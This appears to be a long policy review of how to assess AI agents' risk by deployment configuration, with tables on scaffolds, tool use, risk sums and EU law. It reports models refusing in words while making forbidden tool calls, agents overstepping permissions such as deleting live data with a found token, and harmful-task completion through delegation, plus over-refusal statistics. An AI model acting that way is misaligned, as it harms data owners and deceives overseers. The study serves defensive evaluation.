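The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Scaffolds can still matter despite this small share. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, and models asked directly gave safe answers to 90.8% of the bias questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. A scaffold can also have an average effect close to zero because it raises one model's score and lowers another's, as map-reduce did on sycophancy. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model resisted agreeing with the user.

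| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

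Map-reduce substantially worsens Opus 4.6's results and greatly improves Llama 4's, but a developer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it is harmless here.

The difference may depend on what information each model passed to its sub-agents. The sycophancy questions include details about the user, such as politics or opinions. Opus 4.6 repeated these details in its sub-questions about half the time, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Opus 4.6 resisted agreeing with the user 46.0% of the time when it left the details out, but only 18.7% when it included them. Llama 4 showed a similar split, at 35.8% and 12.4%. This could be because sub-agents can't tailor their answers to views that aren't in their prompts. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions where a model repeats the user's details may be the ones most likely to produce sycophantic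 answers anyway.

The average score on the over-refusal benchmark can rise even when a model refuses fewer harmful requests, because 375 of the 500 requests are harmless and only 125 are harmful. A model that complied with every request would score 75%, slightly more than the six models averaged when asked directly. Map-reduce raised the average by 8.4 points. Part of the gain was a real improvement, since GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, down from 94.4% to 83.2%.

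The critic also had mixed effects. It raised the share of correct "unknown" answers from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions whose passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage did. A further experiment suggests that the wording of a scaffold's instructions matters more than the number of calls. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied how strongly the instructions warned against bias. Mild warnings never changed a model's BBQ accuracy by more than 4 points. Strong warnings lowered it in all six models, including by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2.

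All these tests concern bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. The ReAct agent's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's text, so no model could send an email or delete a file. The results show a scaffold can change a model's answers, but they don't show whether a model becomes more willing to cause harm when it can act.

### Refusing in words while making the call

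Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools with invented data for regulated fields such as medicine and finance. They then requested things the rules forbade, usually using a known technique for getting around refusals. One program checked every tool call against the rules, and another checked the model's final message for refusals. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also queried clinical records and exported a document.

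The table gives percentages of runs under a neutral system prompt and under one that told the model to check that each action was authorised.

| Model | No forbidden call (neutral) | No forbidden call (safety prompt) | Refusal in text plus a forbidden call (neutral) | Refusal in text plus a forbidden call (safety prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 21 | 7 |
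| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 7 | 4 |

Most models fairly rarely refused in text while also making the forbidden call, partly because they often made the call without refusing at all. With the safety prompt, this contradiction occurred 219 times, in about 5% of runs. It was most common when the system prompt encouraged tool use. Under that prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7.2% of the runs in which it refused in text.

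Some of these runs are less contradictory than they look. The model writes its refusal in the final message, after its tool calls, so it may have looked up a patient's records, seen what they contained and declined to pass them on. Declining is better than revealing the records, but the lookup may already have broken the law. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that they can't always tell such a model from one that says one thing and does another.

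They also warn that Claude's lead mostly reflects a reluctance to use tools, since it made no tool calls in 74% of the neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This comparison seems unfair to Claude because it excludes runs with no calls, and making no call is usually the right response to a forbidden request. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a run with a tool call was very likely to fail.

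Blocking forbidden calls in software reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted such calls about as often as before. Operators therefore can't count on a blocked action to make an agent less likely to attempt another.

### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* compares a model's words with its tool calls in the same run, so it can't show whether the model would have behaved better in a plain chat. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) compared chat with tool use in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They tested eight open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can examine. They gave the models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents, and changed the setting in steps from chat to tool use. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

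| Model | Plain chat | Told to act as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 points from the first condition to the last. Telling a model to act as an agent made little difference on its own. The drop began when the model was shown the relevant tools, even though it was told to reply in ordinary prose.

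*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3 14B. The low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Command R made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

A refusal in chat does tell a tester something about how the same model will act. Qwen3 14B refused 75.3% of harmful requests in chat, and its unsafe-call rate was 51.9% for those requests and 54.4% for all harmful requests. The rate x for the requests it had not refused therefore satisfies

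0.753 × 0.519 + 0.247 × x = 0.544

which gives x ≈ 0.62. So a refusal in chat went with a drop in the rate of unsafe calls from about 62% to 52%. For Llama 3.1 70B the same calculation gives a drop from about 48% to 23%, which is more useful but still far from a guarantee.

Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the requests along with the tools, because the tool versions named the functions to use. Some of the difference may come from the wording, and some would probably appear between two chat versions of the same request. A system prompt with safety reminders narrowed the gap from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B.

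There is less evidence about closed models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) covers GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which made a tool call for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of harmless ones, so they evidently still distinguished between the two. Anthropic's coding-agent test of Mythos 5.1 also suggests that a model with powerful tools can still refuse most malicious requests. None of these comparisons between chat and tools includes the leading models of late 2026.

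### Browser agents, alone and in teams

Cartagena and Teixeira recount a 2024 study in which Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the figure reflects the combined effect of the browser and the rewriting.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reused the same browser tasks to study what happens when several agents share the work. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10 of the 100 harmful tasks and took some harmful action in another 14. The study had no chat condition, so these lower numbers don't show that the gap between chat and browser has closed.

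GPT-4o completed between 27 and 38 of the harmful tasks when a coordinator directed specialised agents, each limited to actions such as clicking or filling in forms, but only 3 to 5 when the coordinator directed one general-purpose agent. A specialist told to type text into a box isn't given the context that would show the text is part of a fraud, much as a sub-agent in map-reduce isn't given the answer options. This explains only part of the difference, because refusals at the planning stage also fell, from 75 tasks with a single agent to between 40 and 45 with specialists. The coordinator was apparently more likely to proceed when it could delegate the steps.

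The effect of teamwork varied with the kind of task. On 160 harmful programming tasks, every team completed more than the single agent, at 14% to 26% compared with 9%. On 44 desktop tasks, no team differed from the single agent by more than two tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

### Why a model might refuse less with tools

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training is responsible. Developers have mostly trained models to refuse by rating the text they write, so models may not refuse as reliably when they choose tool calls. Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training failed to prevent misalignment when a model moved from chat to agentic tasks.

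Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence inside the models that fits this account. They identified a pattern of activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in chat, then tested it on requests made with tools. There, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal for harm was therefore still present with tools, but the models refused only when it was much stronger than in chat. The difference in refusals was largest for requests that the signal marked as only mildly harmful. They can't tell which stage of training caused this, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

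Gupta and colleagues also restored the internal refusal signal in five models to the level it had in chat. In four of them, this prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe tool calls, mostly because the model made no call at all. In the fifth, Gemma 3, it prevented 90%, but that figure is based on a small number of cases. A weakened refusal signal seems to explain only part of the problem in most of the models.

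Another possibility is that the role description, tool instructions and tool specifications in an agent's prompt dilute the request. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, adding this material cut refusals of harmful requests from 58% to 3% with the same model and request. The steps in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment suggest that the tool descriptions matter more than the role description. Neither result shows whether the model reacts to the tools or to the extra text. A tester could check this by adding equally long descriptions of something irrelevant.

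Gupta and colleagues counted the model's first call, before any tool had returned anything, so instructions hidden in tool output can't explain the differences they measured. Such instructions still matter in real use, and resistance to them also varies with the setting. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that two models that resisted handwritten attacks in a browser often followed them when acting as coding agents.

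The hardest explanation to rule out is that researchers score chat and tool use differently. Rodríguez and colleagues had a language model judge the chat answers but looked for particular tool calls once tools were visible, so the scoring method changed just as refusals began to fall. The fall would look larger than it was if the judge counted "I have no way to send that email" as a refusal, and smaller if a failed attempt at a tool call counted as one. Such errors can be large. Gringras found that counting refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, turning one 3.6-point rise for DeepSeek V3.2 into a 14.2-point fall.

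A change of method can't easily explain the differences between models, though, because the change applied to all of them. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused almost equally often in chat, but when told to use their tools, Gemma refused 78.0% of the harmful requests and Llama refused 9.6%.

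## How to assess a particular configuration

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B looked equally safe in chat, so a company choosing between them would have to test each model with the tools the company planned to give it. A full assessment also has to cover what the agent can reach, how capable it is and how much damage it could do. It makes sense to check what the agent can reach first, because there is no need to test whether it would wipe a database it can't access.

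### From an inventory to a list of harms

The assessor first lists the agent's tools, the permissions behind each tool and every credential the agent could use. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard format for this, modelled on the component lists that software companies keep for their products. The format has fields for permissions, stored memory, approval rules and logs, and an assessor can mark a field as unknown. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. A company with less time could start with Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, which has seven questions on topics such as credentials, logs and human oversight. The answers point to missing safeguards but don't measure the risk.

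An inventory records only what somebody declared, so it would miss the deployment key in the office agent's file store unless somebody had searched the files. The assessor therefore searches everything the agent can read for working credentials, works out the reachable set pass by pass, and identifies the harmful outcomes. For the office agent, these include lost files, leaked data and wiped bookings.

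*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. A list of harms is easier to complete. The office agent could use its shell in too many ways to list, but the company has only a few things it must not lose.

### Separate tests for ability and behaviour

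To test ability, the assessor gives the model a strong scaffold, a generous budget and, where possible, a version with its refusals removed. A weak setup would understate what the agent could do after the next update to its software. The assessor needs this test only for routes that take skill, such as breaking into the publishing system without a key. Most companies can't get a version of the model without refusals, so they have to rely on the developer's results for those routes.

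Behaviour tests should use the scaffold, system prompt and tools that the company will deploy, and the instructions its staff actually write. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of small firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that a firm has probably never consciously made. It adds that vendors' evaluations specify tasks precisely, while a customer may describe the job in a sentence. For the office agent, a tester could copy the file store, plant a fake deployment key and some malicious emails, and count how often the agent uses the key or follows a malicious email's instructions.

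If a person has to approve the agent's actions, the tester should also plant bad requests to see whether that person catches them. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, recommend using harmless requests and blocking them before they take effect. They would class the agent as one that handles whole tasks by itself if the logs show people accepting everything by reflex, even if its settings require approval.

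### Severity and recovery

*AURA-Eval* (2026) separates several factors that make an outcome severe, including intensity, scale and reversibility. Leaking a password to a thousand strangers instead of one increases the scale of the harm but not its intensity. Reversibility has both a technical and a practical side. The office manager may be able to restore a deleted guest list from a backup, but she can't undo a leak once a stranger has read the list.

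Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the chance of recovery as the chance of detecting the harm times the chance of repairing it once detected. If the manager has a 90% chance of noticing a deletion before the backups expire, and an 80% chance of restoring the files after that, her chance of getting them back is 72%. A capable attacker lowers both chances by suppressing logs and acting faster than the repair team, so recovery may be least likely for the largest losses.

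### The risk as a sum

The assessor can now combine the results for a fixed period, such as a year:

risk = Σ (chance of attempt × chance of success × severity), over all reachable harmful outcomes

An "attempt" here can be a mistake, so an agent that starts to delete the wrong folder has attempted the deletion even though it meant no harm. The chance of success is the chance that the harm follows once the agent has started. If a harm could happen several times a year, the assessor should replace the chance of attempt with the expected number of attempts.

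An agent is more likely to attempt a harmful action during a longer task because each step is another opportunity. If each step has a 0.01% chance of a harmful action, a thousand-step task has about a 9.5% chance of at least one.

The sum runs over outcomes because a sum over tools can mislead. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each read-only internal tool a weight of 0.5 and each tool for irreversible changes a weight of 5. If an assessor added these weights, an agent with 40 read-only tools would score 20, while an agent with three tools for irreversible payments would score 15. *Recursive Governance* uses a bounded sum instead of a plain one for this reason. In a sum over outcomes, a tool adds nothing unless it opens a route to some harm.

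### The office agent with invented numbers

Suppose the office agent has administrator rights over the mailbox, the file store and its own machine. The manager considers two safer versions. In the first, she switches the mailbox and file accounts to read-only but leaves the shell's internet connection and the deployment key in place. In the second, she also disconnects the shell from the internet and replaces the key with one the agent can't read. The probabilities and costs in the table are invented and cover one year.

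| Harmful outcome | Chance of attempt | Success as administrator | Success with read-only accounts | Success with read-only accounts, no internet and no key | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong summary leads to a bad decision | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | $500 |
| The company loses files | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% | $20,000 |
| Private data reaches an attacker | 5% | 80% | 80% | 2% | $100,000 |
| The agent wipes customers' bookings | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0% | $500,000 |
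| **Expected cost per year** | | **$10,100** | **$9,100** | **$200** | |

For the administrator version, the wiped bookings add 0.02 × 0.50 × $500,000, or $5,000, to the expected cost. Switching the accounts to read-only saves only $1,000 a year, because the agent can still read the key, publish code with it and send data out through the shell. The second version removes those routes and cuts the expected cost by 98%. The remaining 2% chance of a leak allows for the manager clicking a link in a summary when the link's address contains private data.

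The example simplifies by assuming that the chance of an attempt is the same in all three versions, though Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls left attempts about as common as before. Other changes to the administrator version would affect different terms.

| Change to the administrator version (invented) | Term it moves | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | $10,100 |
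| A model half as likely to attempt each harm | Attempt | $5,050 |
| A reviewer who stops four in five attempts to wipe bookings | Success, from 50% to 10% for bookings | $6,100 |
| A more able model that usually completes the attack on bookings | Success, from 50% to 90% for bookings | $14,100 |
| Backups that the agent can't reach | Severity, down to $1,000 for files and $50,000 for bookings | $4,650 |

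A new scaffold can move both attempt and success, and its effect on each may differ from one model to another.

Nobody could know that the chance of an attempt on the bookings is 2%. The administrator version would cost $5,600 a year if the chance were 0.2%, and $55,100 if it were 20%. The most restricted version costs $200 in either case, because the agent can't reach the bookings. The manager can therefore be much more confident about which version is safest than about any of the totals.

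A 1% chance of losing $500,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5,000. A small company could survive losing $5,000 but perhaps not $500,000, so the assessor should report the largest loss the agent could cause alongside the total expected cost.

### When to assess again

Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void an assessment, including a new field of use, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of an important safeguard, a new way for agents to delegate work, and a change of model or scaffold that could alter tested behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains an assessment template for companies to complete, with evidence for each answer, before deployment and again at every change of authority.

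The assessor doesn't always have to start over when a configuration changes. If someone adds a credential, she has to work out the reachable set again and examine any new harms. If the model is replaced, she has to test ability and behaviour again, and the new model may also widen the reachable set. If the backups stop working, she can keep the probabilities and revise the severity.

Software can catch some of these changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their inventories, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program identified the type of change every time. But the program compared declared records, so it would miss a password that a colleague had saved in a shared folder. The company should also repeat the search for credentials on a schedule.

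### Two published methods

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework is for organisations that run many agents and can't give each one a custom assessment. Khoo and colleagues grade a system by its "capabilities", meaning the actions it can take with its tools and resources, such as running code or making payments. This is close to contextual capability and depends little on what the model could do in other circumstances.

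They prefer capabilities to single tools because several search tools may do the same job, while one tool for the code-sharing site GitHub allows many different actions. An organisation that wrote rules for each tool would have to keep rewriting them.

A team using ARC identifies the system's capabilities, then uses a register to look up the risks associated with those capabilities and with the system's components and design. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, discards those below the organisation's thresholds, and applies the recommended controls to the rest. In one worked example, 10 of 38 risks remain for a research agent that searches the web, and they need 17 controls. In another, 25 of 48 remain for an agent that builds web apps. The second company's lower threshold for likelihood explains part of the difference.

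The research agent's company keeps only risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it would discard a rare catastrophe with a likelihood of 2. The app builder's example rates the deletion of files and databases at 3 for impact because the agent deploys apps only to a staging environment. That reasoning is weak, because the PocketOS agent was also working in staging when it found a token and deleted live data. An assessor using ARC should work out everything the agent can reach before scoring the impact.

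*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each of these in turn at its highest plausible level, holding the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the office agent, an assessor might hold the model fixed and imagine the widest access the agent could plausibly gain.

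The assessors then break each scenario into steps. A simplified version of the calculation is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure could be partial evidence of how likely one step is. The assessors place the final likelihood in one of nine bands. The highest band covers odds between one in ten and even, and the lowest covers odds of less than one in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts the likelihood band and severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9.

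The report card shows the highest risk level in each area, so a long list of minor risks can't dilute a serious one. But the maximum doesn't show reductions in smaller risks. In the administrator version of the office agent, wiped bookings are the largest risk, so if the manager prevented the data leaks, the maximum would stay the same even though the expected cost would fall by $4,000.

| | ARC | Probabilistic risk assessment for AI |
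|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | The system's components, design and capabilities, with the organisation's scores for impact and likelihood | Test results, system details and expert judgement about each step of a scenario |
| What it produces | A list of relevant risks and the controls for them | Risk levels from 0 to 9, with a record of the scenarios and reasoning |
| Evidence offered for it | Two hypothetical examples | Expert review, and a spreadsheet in its first user testing |

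Neither method has evidence that the systems it rates as riskier go on to cause more harm. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that the country's national framework points to ARC for sample controls, which shows that officials find it useful but doesn't show that its scores are accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that rare events offer little data for checking estimates, and that two assessments of the same system may not match exactly. Researchers could at least test consistency by having several teams assess the same agent. They could also compare scores with later incidents, though only for harms that happen often enough to provide useful data.

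Both methods rely on scales whose numbers are mostly labels. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) shows why an assessor shouldn't treat such numbers as quantities. It rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies them, but uses the product only to look up a category. An unlikely event with a high impact and a likely event with a low impact both score 3 and count as medium risks, though a company would probably want to handle them very differently.

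### A million configurations

A developer that offers 20 optional tools lets customers build 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would take about 20 years. If each tool could be absent, read-only or fully enabled, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations, before counting different scaffolds and environments.

A ceiling test reduces part of this work. The assessor switches on all the tools and permissions that any customer could have, and works out what the agent can reach. With the same model and environment, an agent with fewer tools and permissions can't reach anything more, because on every pass it can do and obtain only what the fully equipped agent can. If the fully equipped agent can't reach the payroll system, none of the million smaller configurations can. An approval step restricts permissions, so the assessor has to remove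 it for this test.

This argument lets us bound what an agent can reach, but not how often it will succeed in a test. Extra tools can get in a model's way, as SWE-agent's search tool did when it showed one match at a time, so an agent may perform better with fewer of them. A tester who runs only the fully equipped agent could underestimate how well a simpler one performs, so she should also try a few configurations with fewer tools and strong scaffolds.

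Behaviour has no similar limit. Suppose the office agent normally moves old files to an archive and the manager takes away the archiving tool. The agent can't reach anything new, but it may start deleting files to make room. If this raised the chance of a mistaken deletion from 10% to 30% (invented figures), the expected cost of lost files would rise from $1,000 to $3,000. Changing the scaffold can also shift behaviour in either direction. For example, splitting up a question made Opus 4.6 more likely to agree with the user and Llama 4 less likely.

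### The case for assessing the model alone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can connect it to any tools. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that copies of such models spread quickly, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already has thousands of versions with every guardrail deliberately removed. A criminal who builds a hacking agent from one of them won't have its configuration assessed. The developer's assessment may be the last one before the harm, so the developer has to assume that the model will be given the most dangerous tools.

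Similar reasoning applies to models that stay on the developer's servers. Customers add tools after release, so an agent may change within days of being assessed. The model usually changes less often, and every customer can use the same assessment of its abilities. If each company tested the same model's hacking skills, they would mostly repeat one another's work.

Customers also can't run the hardest tests, which require a version of the model without refusals and often specialist knowledge of weapons or computer security. The developer has both or can share access with an outside body such as AISI. A hotel-booking company can't realistically find out whether its office agent could discover an unknown flaw in the publishing system.

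### The case for assessing configurations

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions make no sense without a context. Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain a request to open an attachment before an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails like these, and marketers would lose a useful tool.

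Disinformation poses the same problem. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners. They also conclude that testers should attack models mainly to get early warning of what adversaries will be able to do.

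Their third example is less convincing now. They argued in March 2024 that information about pathogens was already easy to find, and that would-be bioterrorists mainly struggled with the laboratory work. By Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5.1 can already give meaningful help with known biological weapons. A developer needs to know that before it decides who may use the model, even if many of the individual questions look like ordinary biology.

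The phishing argument is also somewhat weaker for agents. A chat model is given only the email, but an agent that runs the whole campaign may also build the fake login page and collect the passwords, which makes it much more likely to recognise the fraud. An attacker can still hide the purpose by dividing the work among several agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some exceptions, such as for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so blanket statements in either direction don't help. His reply is a fair correction to the essay's title, but it leaves open how to divide the work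 of assessment.

Evidence for assessing configurations is more direct for accidents and attacks on agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) scores threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents separately for each way of deploying it. The highest-scoring threats for a single agent differ from those for agents that share a tool server. The scores are analysts' ratings before any safeguards, so they don't measure how often attacks would succeed, but they do show that using one ranking for every deployment would lead some companies to choose the wrong defences.

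### One ceiling and many lighter checks

The two cases suggest a division of labour. The developer would make one demanding assessment of each model's abilities, using the best scaffold and the largest budget it can justify. Each company deploying the model would then do a lighter check of its own configuration. Hsu and colleagues similarly hold that a developer's test results can support, but never replace, an assessment of a deployment.

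The loss at PocketOS shows that the lighter check would have to cover the credentials an agent can reach and what they allow, as well as its tools. A ceiling assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 wouldn't have prevented the loss, since nobody doubted that the model could send one deletion request. A check of the configuration could have, but only if the assessor had searched the agent's files, found the token and learned what it allowed. If the assessor had used a form that covered only the agent's tools, the configuration would probably have passed.

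The developer's assessment matters more when an attack takes skill. If the hotel-booking company moved its office agent to GPT-6 Astra, it would learn from OpenAI's "Critical" rating, not its own tests, that it should disconnect the shell from the publishing system.

The lighter check can't measure rare behaviour. If an agent causes no harm in n independent test runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The worked example assumed a 2% yearly chance that the agent would try to wipe the bookings, which is 0.008% a day over 250 working days. A tester would need about 37,500 clean simulated days to show that the rate was no higher. No small company will run that many, but it can confirm in an afternoon that the database refuses the agent's login. A light check should therefore focus mostly on what the agent can reach, and use behaviour tests to find common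 failures.

Large organisations can share some of the assessment work among agents. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on one internal platform. They propose assessing such a platform once and using software to limit what any agent built on it can do. Each agent would then need only a short profile, much of which the platform could generate automatically. A single agent that exceeded the limit would void the platform's assessment and every profile that relied on it. The proposal is a working draft. The limit would cover only what agents are permitted to do, so it would not show whether they do their jobs well, and a bank would still need the developer's results on the model's ability.

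This division of work fails when an attacker downloads a model, because the attacker is then the deployer and has no reason to make the second check. The developer must therefore rely on the ceiling assessment alone when deciding whether to publish the weights, even though an attacker may get more out of the model than the developer's testers did.

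## What laws, standards and company policies require

European law already divides assessment between the company that makes a model and the companies that use it. The EU's AI Act sets special duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Separate rules apply to products built on those models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out how much of a configuration the model's provider has to consider. Providers can sign the code to help show compliance with the Act, but signing isn't conclusive proof. The Commission expects the chapter to be relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

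### Affordances in the EU's code

The chapter covers models "and not AI systems", but it counts versions with access to different tools as the same model. A provider assessing the risk has to consider these versions together, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. The provider also has to consider other software that it can reasonably foresee people connecting to the model.

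The code's list of possible sources of risk separates capabilities, propensities and affordances, much as Sharkey and colleagues did in their plan for audits. The affordances and related factors include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as well as the level of human oversight, the number of users and how vulnerable the surrounding environment is.

The list doesn't include the permissions behind a tool or the credentials an agent might find. The list is open-ended, so a provider could add them, but a provider could also follow it without distinguishing a read-only database account from an administrator's. That kind of distinction mattered most at PocketOS, where the token had too much access.

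Affordances also matter less when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, because it must define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". It may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The tools a model can use influence which risks the provider studies and how it runs its tests, but the tier depends mainly on what the model can do. This is close to the rival view, in which the developer gives the model good tools and then rates the model.

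### Whose tools, and whose budget?

The code requires the provider's testers to match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to each risk. Their elicitation must also match "the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". Expected use includes the products the provider is planning or considering. It also includes products the provider knows people have built on similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model.

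Testing a model as misusers would use it measures the upper limit of what it can do. Testing it as customers are expected to use it partly accounts for its configuration, because a provider that expects customers to run its model as a coding agent with a shell can't rely on tests in a chat window. But the provider can test a typical coding agent and still doesn't have to examine what a particular company's shell can reach.

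The code doesn't specify how much a misuser can spend, so each provider has to decide this when it writes its risk scenarios. The code is much more specific about thieves who might steal a model's weights, and describes one class of them as roughly ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million. That budget would pay for several thousand runs like those of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network, which had a median cost of $168. A provider that assumed misusers had similar resources would have to test with far larger budgets than most elicitation studies used.

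The code also requires providers to add an "appropriate" safety margin for under-elicitation, later improvements in the model and people getting around safeguards, but it gives no figure or method for calculating one. Testing teams should get enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. For most risks, the code considers at least 20 business days an appropriate amount of time for testing.

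### The model's provider and the agent's deployer

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is an AI system and typically contains a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules for both can apply. The model's autonomy or tool use can also be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, which changes the rules that apply to it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

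According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), when a company builds an agent on another company's model, EU law regulates both the model and the agent system, and up to three parties have duties. The model's provider is responsible for the model. The company that builds the agent is the system's provider, and the company that uses it is the deployer, though one company may be both. If the hotel-booking company bought its office agent from a software firm that used a Claude model, Anthropic would be the model's provider, the software firm the system's provider, and the hotel-booking company the deployer.

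Only the hotel-booking company would know about the deployment key in its file store. The code requires the model's provider to document how others integrate the model into their systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The limit is sensible because a provider can't document files it has never seen, but it means the provider may never learn which permissions a deployer has granted.

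The rules require model providers to supply certain documentation to the companies that build on their models, and to make it easier for those companies and for users to report serious incidents. Both requirements help after a model has shipped or something has gone wrong, but neither gives the provider a list of an agent's credentials beforehand.

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May. An agent that files documents and answers routine email would probably not be classed as high-risk. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products.

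Under one of the postponed rules, certain deployers of high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start, and update the assessment if relevant details change during use, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This is closer to a check of the configuration than anything in the code. But the assessment is about people's rights, so it could cover a leak of customers' data without covering a deleted backup.

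### Enforcement so far

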